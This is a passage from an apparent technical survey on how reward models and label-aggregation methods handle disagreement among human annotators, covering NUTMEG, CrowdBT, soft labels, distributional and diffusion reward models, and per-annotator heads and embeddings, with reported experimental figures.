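Two rounds have turned a 60–40 split of opinion into near-certainty. The two annotators in the minority now have an accuracy of 0.60, even though they would stand by every answer they gave. The two people outvoted in the earlier example also had accuracies of 0.6, and they could have been careless or, like these two, could have had a different preference.

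### A true answer for each group

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) measured the same failure in simulations. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. The groups held opposite opinions on some items, and annotators sometimes ignored their group's opinion and answered at random. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid–Skene and majority vote continued to recover the majority's opinions but increasingly missed the minority's. MACE, a related model in which an annotator either gives the true label or answers without regard to it, did the same.

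NUTMEG extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group. Each annotator has a competence, which is the probability that they give their group's label on any item. Otherwise, they answer from their own fixed habits, such as mostly choosing "yes". The developer supplies the group memberships, and the model estimates the groups' labels and each person's competence together. A minority annotator who agrees with others in that group can therefore have high competence.

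In the simulations, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's opinions with little loss for the majority. Its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. When 30% of annotators belonged to the minority, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions. When only 10% did, even 15 labels per item gave lower accuracy, because many items had too few labels from the minority. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when divisive items were very rare.

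These simulations favour NUTMEG because their data match the model's assumptions, including that everyone in a group shares one opinion of each item. Real groups are less uniform. Ali and colleagues found low agreement on toxicity within every group they tested. NUTMEG would give a low competence score to someone who consistently differs from their own group, just as Dawid–Skene does to a minority annotator.

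Ivey and colleagues also tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers on the cleaned labels and compared the predictions with the answers of annotators left out of training. For politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's distribution of answers better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or all the original labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions of offensiveness in these data did not vary systematically by group, in which case grouping annotators this way would not help. They found many items that people could reasonably read in different ways, such as encouraging remarks that contained swearing.

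### Annotators' errors in pairwise comparisons

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model allow for unreliable annotators. Let Δ again be the score gap in favour of y. In CrowdBT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, annotator h reports the choice that the scores favour with probability η_h and otherwise reverses it:

P(h prefers y to y′) = η_h σ(Δ) + (1 − η_h) σ(−Δ)

Here "the choice" is a random draw from the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator with η = 1 follows that model exactly, and one with η = 0.5 picks either option with equal probability. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which is the same as giving every annotator an η of 0.95.

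The alternative is to multiply the score gap by a consistency parameter:

P(h prefers y to y′) = σ(β_h Δ)

A large β_h means annotator h nearly always picks the higher-scoring response, and β_h = 0 means they choose at random. Doubling every β and halving every score doesn't change any prediction, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average β to 1.

These formulas describe different kinds of error. An annotator with η = 0.8 goes against the scores about 20% of the time even when the gap between them is very large, which fits slips such as pressing the wrong key. An annotator with β = 0.5 goes against the scores 27% of the time when the gap is 2 but only 5% of the time when it is 6, which fits someone who has trouble seeing small differences.

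Both use a single set of scores for everyone, so they have the same weakness as Dawid–Skene. In the earlier population, 60% of people prefer response A with probability 0.9 and 40% prefer it with probability 0.2. If the scores match the larger group, the smaller group's answers fit perfectly with η = 0.125 or β = −0.63. The model then counts a vote for B by someone in the smaller group as evidence that A is better. A developer could restrict η to at least 0.5, or β to at least zero, but then those votes would have no influence on the scores.

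An annotator can also have a low β because they consistently prefer something unrelated to the scores. Suppose most annotators care about length and one cares only about tone. If tone and length are unrelated in the data, that person's β will be near zero, as it would be for someone who clicks at random. Telling the two apart requires either a model that can represent a second preference or evidence that the person would answer the same way again.

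### What repeat labels add

As the earlier comparison of populations showed, second labels can reveal how much people differ. Labels from different people can't do this for a single pair. Whether everyone prefers A with probability 0.62 or the population is mixed with the same average, two people agree 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of the time. If errors are independent, one person in the uniform population also repeats their answer 52.9% of the time, but in the mixed population the figure is

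0.6 × (0.9² + 0.1²) + 0.4 × (0.2² + 0.8²) = 76.4%

Two people in the mixed population disagree 47.1% of the time, while one person disagrees with themselves 23.6% of the time. Random error therefore explains half the disagreement and stable differences explain the rest. If A is the rate at which two people agree and S is the rate at which one person repeats an answer, the share due to stable differences is

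(S − A) / (1 − A)

An agreement rate alone is not enough to separate random error from real differences of preference. Pairs of InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If each contractor would also repeat their own choices 73% of the time, all the disagreement is random error. If they would repeat 95% of their choices, about four-fifths of the disagreement comes from stable differences between contractors.

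Developers can learn something about annotators' tastes without having them label any item twice. If an annotator keeps choosing the shorter response across many pairs, they probably prefer brevity. But if a stable preference concerns only one item, developers can't tell it from a mistake until the annotator labels that item again.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which can fail when people remember their first answers. If people in the uniform population remembered and repeated their first answer 20% of the time, their self-agreement would rise from 52.9% to 62.3%. The formula would then attribute 20% of the disagreement to stable differences that don't exist. A long delay between answers reduces this problem but gives people time to change. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels of the same texts at an earlier and a later stage of an annotation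 project, where a changed label may show that the annotator has learned something.

Measured self-consistency varies with the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of similarity. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The two versions used much the same sequence of labels, shifted by one step. One expert can't establish a general rate, but the result shows that changes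 in a person's labels need not be random noise. Neither study measured preferences between two chatbot responses, so neither provides the S needed for the InstructGPT example.

Repeat labels cost money without adding new items. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a cheaper check for comparisons. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, so a cycle, in which they choose C over A, suggests inconsistency. The check misses a lot, because a person who chooses at random produces a cycle in only a quarter of triples.

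Self-consistency can also count toward a score for each annotator. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines annotators' agreement with themselves and their average agreement with others, using a weight that the developer sets. If only agreement with others counts, annotators who consistently hold a minority view score badly. They score well if only self-agreement counts, but so does someone who always picks the first response.

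### Asking annotators to review their own labels

A more direct way to find mistakes is to ask the people who may have made them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

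In one item, the text gave a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement was that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the statement followed, apparently after reading cents as dollars. Everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation for this answer. Another annotator answered "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. That person also withdrew the label, but two of the others found the explanation reasonable. Everyone accepted "neither", since the text gives only the lowest price.

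Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, but 129 of 878 labels (about 15%) still counted as errors, with each label counted once per item. Keeping only the upheld explanations reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Mistakes and valid differences were both common, often in the same item. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the items came from a collection already known to divide people. Annotators also saw one another's explanations before judging their own, so they may have withdrawn some labels because they were persuaded, not because they had originally made a mistake.

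The second round can be used to test shortcuts for finding errors, such as the obvious one of treating unpopular labels as errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors. Deleting those 100 labels would also have removed 58 that somebody still stood by. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, had 46 errors in its top 100, and a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments had 47. The best overall ranking started from the vote counts and broke ties using a small language model trained on the labels, placing a label higher if the model had given it a low probability during training.

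The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe used only the first-round labels from VariErr, so entrants had to predict some answers that the annotators had since withdrawn. Test scores, too, may therefore need correcting for label noise.

Chew and colleagues used the second-round judgments to test whether the four annotators shared one truth or each had their own. They estimated how much the chance of accepting an explanation varied between items (variance 0.94), judges (1.16), writers of the explanations (0.02), and pairings of writer and judge (0.23). They conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but these numbers are ambiguous. By their own criterion, individual truths should make the variances for writers and pairings much larger than the variance for items, and both are much smaller. The variance between judges is large, but this could just mean that some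 judges were stricter than others.

A separate analysis found that the rate at which people rejected their own explanations varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. This is consistent with annotators having different standards, but it would also occur if one annotator had been careless in the first round or unusually self-critical in the second. With only four annotators, one such person could account for much of the variation.

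## Predicting how a population will split

Some models predict only how people's answers to an item will be distributed, for example that 70% will prefer response A. Developers can train them on data without annotator identifiers, because they don't predict any particular person's answer. The predicted share includes answers given by mistake, so it can differ from the share of people who would prefer A after careful thought.

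### Training on soft labels

The soft-label loss for the Bradley–Terry model is the two-answer case of the cross-entropy. If an item has K possible answers, a share q_k of annotators chose answer k and the model predicts a probability p_k for it, training minimises

−(q₁ log p₁ + … + q_K log p_K)

which is smallest when every p_k equals q_k. Some researchers minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. It differs from the cross-entropy by an amount that does not depend on the model, so it leads to the same predictions.

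If three of five annotators call a comment toxic and the model is trained on a soft label of 60%, its cross-entropy loss is 0.67 for a prediction of 60% and 0.98 for a prediction of 90%. With the majority answer as the label, the losses are 0.51 and 0.11, so training favours the more confident prediction. Soft labels from a few annotators are only rough estimates of how the population would split, but the errors tend to cancel out over many similar items if the model can recognise which items are similar.

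Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained some reward models on soft labels and others on majority labels for the same pairs of responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better response, and on PPE Preference, which records people's choices between responses. The table shows results for their largest model, with eight billion parameters. The losses are average log-losses, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.69.

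| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench loss | PPE accuracy | PPE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 72.6% | 0.58 | 60.4% | 0.66 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 69.0% | 0.90 | 59.9% | 0.91 |
| HelpSteer2 | Soft | 87.1% | 0.42 | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority | 85.1% | 0.44 | 60.0% | 0.67 |

On MultiPref, soft labels helped mainly by reducing overconfidence. The model trained on majority labels had a worse loss than a constant prediction of 50% on both tests, even though it picked the right response more often than not. On HelpSteer2, the loss results were mixed. Soft labels improved accuracy only slightly, and not for every model. A one-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref's soft labels reached 44.7% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 58.6% when trained on majority labels.

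These tests score one winner per pair, so they don't show whether a model can predict how people split. The training data also lacked the most divided pairs, because Fang and colleagues discarded any pair with tied votes.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced majority labels with every annotator's labels, their Bradley–Terry models became less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the average probability that the models gave to the response they favoured fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. As the previous section reported, the models still couldn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

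### Borda count and average usefulness

Even a perfectly predicted split does not show which response is more useful on average. In the Pell Grant example, response B mentions the grant and response A leaves it out. B is 1.2 units more useful on average, but 80% of comparisons favour A. A Bradley–Terry model therefore scores A higher than B by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the minority valued B only two units above A instead of ten, the average would favour A by 0.4 units, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons, even unlimited ones. Fitting a model to ratings by least squares recovers the average, but only if one person's ten units mean the same as another's.

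Pooled scores rank responses by Borda count, which Siththaranjan and colleagues rewrite to show what happens to strength of feeling. Let F_h(v) be the share of all responses that person h values at less than v, counting ties as half. Then

Borda count of y = average over h of F_h(value of y to h)

Each person's values are converted to percentile ranks before averaging, so a lead of ten units counts for no more than a lead of two unless other responses fall in between. This hurts the poorer applicants, although Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

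The researchers ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option a below 0.8 at exactly a. From 0.8 upwards, half the people valued it at 2a and the other half at zero, so the average was still a. The formula gives option 0.7 a Borda count of 0.80 and option 0.9 a Borda count of 0.50. A pooled model therefore ranks 0.7 above 0.9, even though 0.9 has the higher average value. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda counts.

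The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Pooling is therefore most likely to mislead when some responses divide people more than others.

A pooled model can fail to rank a response first even when that response has the highest average value and a majority prefers it to each rival. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. Suppose the first group values X, Y and Z at 10, 1 and 0, and the second values Y, Z and X at 2, 1 and 0. X has the highest average, 5.5 compared with 1.45 for Y, and a majority prefers it to each rival, but the pooled model ranks Y first. If the first group falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45% and X would come first with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn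 that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way, a known weakness of the Borda count.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only through a small score gap, which could equally mean that everyone finds the responses about as good as each other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. The simpler version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the score as a draw from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The probability of preferring y to y′ is then

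Φ((μ − μ′) / √(σ² + σ′²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It then adds up the chance that y's score is the higher one, counting ties as half. It can put weight at both ends of the scale, so it can represent two camps, which a normal distribution cannot. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* also uses a categorical distribution to represent a crowd's preferences.

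The impossibility result applies to both versions. In the Pell Grant example, B's advantage over A has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4 across people. If that advantage were normally distributed, 61% of people would prefer B. Only 20% do, and to match that figure the model has to place B's mean 0.84 combined standard deviations below A's. It therefore ranks A above B, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

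Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested whether their models could detect disagreement with a known cause. The HH-RLHF dataset contains comparisons that annotators made under two sets of instructions, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The models did not see which instructions applied. The researchers measured the effect of such hidden context by

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

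A low r² means that the text explains little of the variation in scores. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the combined labels, but their values for the same data were quite different. An r² is therefore more useful for comparing datasets with one model than for measuring how much disagreement a dataset contains.

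The researchers also used the distributions to make reward models more cautious. They collected prompts designed to get harmful answers from chatbots, each with a safe response and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. The categorical model did so for 32%, but ranking responses by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced this to 13%. The categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

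These experiments had no repeated human labels, but the test by Zhang and colleagues on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did. In the table of their results, "detection" is the probability that a model ranks a pair that strongly divided annotators as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
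|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, everyone's labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, revised training | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The original version identified some of the pairs that divided annotators but predicted poorly which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues changed its training to use the strength of each preference. A score difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They also let the scores of two responses be correlated, since annotators tend to judge similar responses alike.

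The categorical model, which learned from ratings of single responses on a five-point scale, had the best detection score. But about a third of the time, it would rank a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one that divided them. That may be good enough for choosing items to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' responses. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive and found 21 where some chatbots complied and others refused, and eight that were ambiguous. WildBench's judge preferred the compliant response in all 21 cases.

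### The missing scale

The normal model's predictions depend only on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread. Doubling every mean and standard deviation does not change the predictions, so comparisons cannot determine the scale. Adding a constant to every mean does not change them either, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In most preference data, people compare only responses to the same prompt. Each prompt could therefore have its own scale, so a spread of 2 for one prompt and 1 for another doesn't necessarily mean that the first is more divisive. Only the way the network generalises from one text to another links the two scales. Some uses avoid this problem, such as ranking the responses to one prompt by their 1st percentile. Doubling that prompt's scale doubles all the percentiles, so the order stays the same.

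Comparisons reveal little about the spread of preferences. When annotators split evenly on a pair, the means must be equal, but the spread could be anything, since the data would be the same whether annotators were generally indifferent or divided into two opposed camps.

Asking annotators how strongly they feel can separate these cases. Under the cut-offs Zhang and colleagues used, if the means are equal and the combined standard deviation is 0.5, 68% of annotators should report a tie and almost none a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, 13% should report a tie and 62% a significant preference, half of them in each direction. The fixed cut-offs set a scale, which may partly explain why the revised training worked better.

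Fang and colleagues get a scale from anchor labels, which concern a single response. One label records whether the response's quality reaches a low threshold τ₁, and another whether it reaches a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching them, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so σ = 2 and μ = 1. If 98% placed it above the low threshold instead, z₁ would be about 2, giving the same mean with half the spread.

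In simulations where Fang and colleagues knew the true means and spreads, the method recovered both, while models trained only on comparisons did not. On real data, the benefit of anchors varied. The eight-billion-parameter normal model trained on MultiPref scored 78.3% on RewardBench without anchors and between 80.7% and 83.1% with them, depending on the anchors' source. Training on HelpSteer2 gave 88.2% without anchors and 87.6% to 88.8% with them. On PPE Preference, the effect of adding anchors ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

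Fang and colleagues took these anchors from models rather than people, using scores from either an existing reward model, Skywork, or two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. Each source gave a response a single score, so q₁ and q₂ were not shares of people. The learned spread may therefore partly measure how hard the source's scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

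The improvement in accuracy could also come from imitating a better judge, since Skywork alone scored 93.1% on RewardBench. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because one of the DeepSeek judges scored 81.7%, lower than both of the largest models trained with its anchors. One could test the theory directly by asking several people whether each response is at least acceptable and whether it is very good. This test might not need labels for every response, since the smallest models lost little accuracy when the researchers kept only half the anchors.

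### Diffusion reward models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, adapted a technique from image generation to produce score distributions of any shape. A language model, which they leave unchanged during training, first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then learns to remove noise from scores. For a known score r₀, training mixes in random noise ε,

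r_t = √a_t × r₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

where a_t sets how much of the score remains, and the network learns to predict ε. To score a new response, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in ten steps. The result depends on the starting noise, so repeating the process 32 times gives 32 scores, which together approximate a distribution. If similar responses in the training data had scores near 1 and near 4, some runs should end near each, showing two camps.

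The researchers trained their main version on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. They trained a second version on comparisons, which have no ratings, so they assigned the winner and loser of every pair scores a fixed distance apart. The developer therefore chooses this version's scale.

They tested the main version against the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match people's ratings, was 0.80. A baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every response scored 1.03. The model also did better than the baseline on two other measures of distance. For correctness, the model had a lower Wasserstein distance than the baseline (0.85 compared with 1.02), but the baseline did slightly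 better on the other two measures.

The model's distributions were more likely to have separate peaks when people disagreed. For helpfulness, they had separate peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The trend is encouraging, but the model often predicted separate peaks when people largely agreed. Ratings differed by at least two points for about 43% of responses, which implies that only 53% of the distributions with separate peaks were for such responses.

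It is also unclear how many of the disagreements involve two camps. Wang and colleagues found separate clusters in 28% of the sets of helpfulness ratings, but each set has only a few ratings. Even if opinions had a single peak, with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people giving ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, three random ratings would leave at least one unused score between the lowest and highest 40% of the time. Datasets with dozens of ratings per item, such as DICES, would allow a stronger test.

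The distributions had some practical value. On a benchmark of helpfulness comparisons, excluding the 30% of pairs about which the model was least certain raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. One can also use an ordinary reward model to exclude pairs with small score gaps, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the full distribution is necessary. When the model chose among several responses, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score improved its choices by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test.

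### When each pair has one label

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, but a model could still learn about disagreement from the labels on similar pairs. If 100 pairs each contrast a short response with a long one, and different annotators prefer the short one in 70 of them, cross-entropy training should lead the model to predict a probability near 70% for the short response. But a large network may instead memorize each label.

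Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated disagreement using a language model. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its output. If k of the ten judgments favour one response, the margin is

m = |k − 5| / 5

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous verdict. They subtracted the margin from the score gap in the loss for the human label:

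−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

The margin pushes scores further apart when the ten judgments agree. It doesn't change the loss for an evenly split pair, so nothing in the formula directly pulls that pair's prediction towards 50%.

For 150 test pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, adding the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the average estimate from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. On two datasets not used in training, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the average error fell from 26.5 to 23.8 percentage points.

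These improvements are modest and the test is small, with 25 pairs from each of six datasets. The target split is also a guess based on ten outputs from one language model, and the variation among them may have little to do with how much people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can approximate the range of human preferences. They recommend the method only when collecting more human labels costs too much. A developer could check the method by collecting several human labels for a small sample of pairs and comparing the observed splits with the model's ten judgments.

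### What a predicted split cannot tell a decision-maker

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of users will dislike each of ten planned chatbot answers. If the same people dislike all ten, the chatbot fails them every time. If the dislikes are unrelated, almost nobody dislikes all ten, and about 3% of users like every one. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the developer has a much stronger reason to offer an alternative in the first case.

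The split also does not show what kind of alternative would help. If people disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user meant. If they disagree about length, it can let users choose. If they disagree about whether it should answer at all, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give the objections, even with a forecast that 30% of people will object.

Finally, a split among annotators may not match the split among users, and the developer can't correct the mismatch without knowing who gave which answers. Suppose half the annotators are young, half are old, and 70% of all annotators prefer response A. That could mean 70% of each group prefer it, or all the young annotators and only 40% of the old ones. If 80% of users are old, A's support among users is 70% in the first case and 52% in the second.

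## Predicting what each annotator will say

A per-annotator model predicts the label a particular person would give an item. Its inputs are the item and some information about the person, which can be an identifier, a list of traits or the person's past labels. Unlike a predicted split of labels for each answer, these predictions can show whether the same users are likely to dislike ten different answers.

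The main designs differ in how much they learn separately for each annotator, which determines what they can do for a new annotator. The sizes in the table are for BERT-base, a small language model that represents a text as 768 numbers.

| Model | Input besides the item | Numbers learned per person | Prediction for a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Identifier | 1 | Same as for an average annotator |
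| Separate output layers | Identifier | About 1,500 | Average or majority of the known annotators |
| Annotator embedding | Identifier | 768 | From the text alone |
| Experts chosen partly by traits | Identifier and traits | One embedding | From the text and the person's traits |
| Language model shown examples | Past labels, sometimes traits | None | From the person's first few labels |

### An offset for each annotator

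The simplest per-annotator model adds one number to a shared prediction:

rating of item x by annotator h = s(x) + b_h + error

Here s(x) is a score that everyone shares, and the offset b_h is how far above or below it this annotator usually rates.

An annotator might rate everything one point lower than other people do. If the shared model predicts 4, 3 and 5 for three comments and this annotator gives 3, 2 and 4, every prediction is one point too high. An offset of −1 removes this error, and one point is the most it can reduce the average error. If the annotator's ratings also land two points above or below their usual level at random, the shared predictions miss by one point half the time and by three points the other half. With the offset, every prediction misses by two points, so the average error is two points either way.

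Now the same annotator compares responses A and B. The predicted gap between them is

(s(A) + b_h) − (s(B) + b_h) = s(A) − s(B)

A strict annotator's offset, the amount by which they rate everything lower, cancels when they compare two responses. An annotator of average strictness might rate responses A and B 4 and 3, and a strict one 3 and 2, but both prefer A by one point. To predict the strict annotator's comparisons better than a pooled model does, a model has to learn something that depends on both the annotator and the response, such as a liking for short answers. A model that learns only offsets can therefore predict ratings much better than a pooled model but preferences no better. Nearly all experiments on per-annotator models use ratings or categories for single texts, so their gains may come partly from offsets.

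The obvious estimate of an offset is the average gap between a person's labels and the shared predictions, but an average of a few labels is unreliable. If offsets have variance τ² across people, a single label has error variance σ², and both follow normal distributions, the best estimate after n labels is

n / (n + σ²/τ²) × (average gap)

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the estimated offset is half the average gap after four labels and 90% of it after 36. Someone who rates two points low would get an estimated offset of about −1 after four labels. This shrinkage makes predictions more accurate for the population as a whole but less accurate for people with unusual habits, because the model underestimates how unusual they are until it has many of their labels.

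Annotators' habits alone can sometimes predict their ratings better than the text does. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested a model that received only codes for the annotator and the item. Because all the test items were new, the item codes carried no information, and any useful prediction had to come from the annotators' general habits. This model was the worst of those tested on most datasets, but on ratings of how doctors talked to patients, it beat a fine-tuned language model that received the text and the annotator's traits.

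### One output head for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared BERT-base encoder. The encoder turns a text into 768 numbers, and each head turns those into probabilities for two labels. Each head has 768 weights and a constant for each label, or 1,538 parameters in total. An annotator's labels train both their own head and the encoder, so the predictions for each annotator also benefit from the others' labels.

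They tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had checked the posts for hate speech, each labeling about 4,800 of them. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. To score high, a model must find most of the hate speech and be right about most of the posts it flags. The per-annotator models predicted the majority label by taking a majority vote of their own 18 predictions.

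| Model | F1 on individual labels | F1 on majority labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on majority labels | – | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A complete model for each annotator | 60.9 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one layer with 18 outputs | 60.7 | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
| Shared encoder, 18 separate heads | 63.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate models did poorly on majority labels, presumably because each learned from only one person's labels. Separate heads did best, even at predicting the majority. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest this is because training on individual labels preserves each annotator's consistency, which majority voting can lose. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different annotators, majority voting may label one as hate speech and the other as harmless, even though every annotator was consistent.

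The size of the gain is less certain. With two possible labels, a single layer with 18 outputs can represent the same predictions as 18 separate heads, because it also has separate weights for each annotator. Yet its F1 on majority labels was 2.6 points lower than that of the separate heads, a larger gap than the 2.2 points between the heads and the ordinary model. Training details may therefore account for some of the differences in the table.

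The heads also gave a useful estimate of disagreement. The variance of their predictions for a post correlated more closely with the variance of the actual labels than an ordinary model's confidence did.

A head predicts poorly when its annotator has supplied too few labels. The researchers also used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled for emotions. In its training set, 29 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels and six had fewer than 100. On average, only 1.6% of an annotator's labels marked a comment as fearful, so a head with 100 labels would have one or two examples of fear, and some heads had none. The multi-head model beat the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. A head needs more labels when the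 answers it must learn are rarer, but excluding the people who labelled least means the model no longer learns their opinions.

Grouping annotators is another way to deal with scarce labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains a model for each cluster. It reports better results than majority-vote or individual models. Each cluster has more labels than any of its members, but its model can't represent the differences between those members.

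### Annotator embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns as a representation of something, in this case a person. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, added each annotator's embedding to the vector that BERT and similar models use to classify a text. They first multiplied it by a weight,

α = (W₁ × text embedding) · (W₂ × annotator embedding)

so the person's influence can be strong for some texts and weak for others. All annotators share the matrices W₁ and W₂.

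The researchers also tried an "annotation embedding", which has no learned parameters specific to each person. The model learns a vector for each possible label and averages the vectors of the labels that the person gave to other items. This average depends on how often the person used each label, but not on which texts they gave it to. It works like a more flexible offset, and comparing it with the annotator embedding gives an idea of how much a model can learn about people beyond these habits. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base on new texts from annotators it had seen in training.

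| Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Text only | With label habits | With annotator embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five-point scale | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1% | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Emotion | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0% | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3% | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Language inference | 496 | 24 | 40.8% | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| Hate speech | 819 | 60 | 75.1% | 76.7% | 75.7% |

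The largest gain was on sentiment, and it came from label habits alone. On the humour task, where annotators chose the funnier text or called a tie, label habits added only 2.5 points. If the order of the two texts was arbitrary, the only habits to learn were ones such as how readily someone calls a tie. The annotator embedding added 3.9 points, which may include real differences in sense of humour. These results fit the argument about offsets, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

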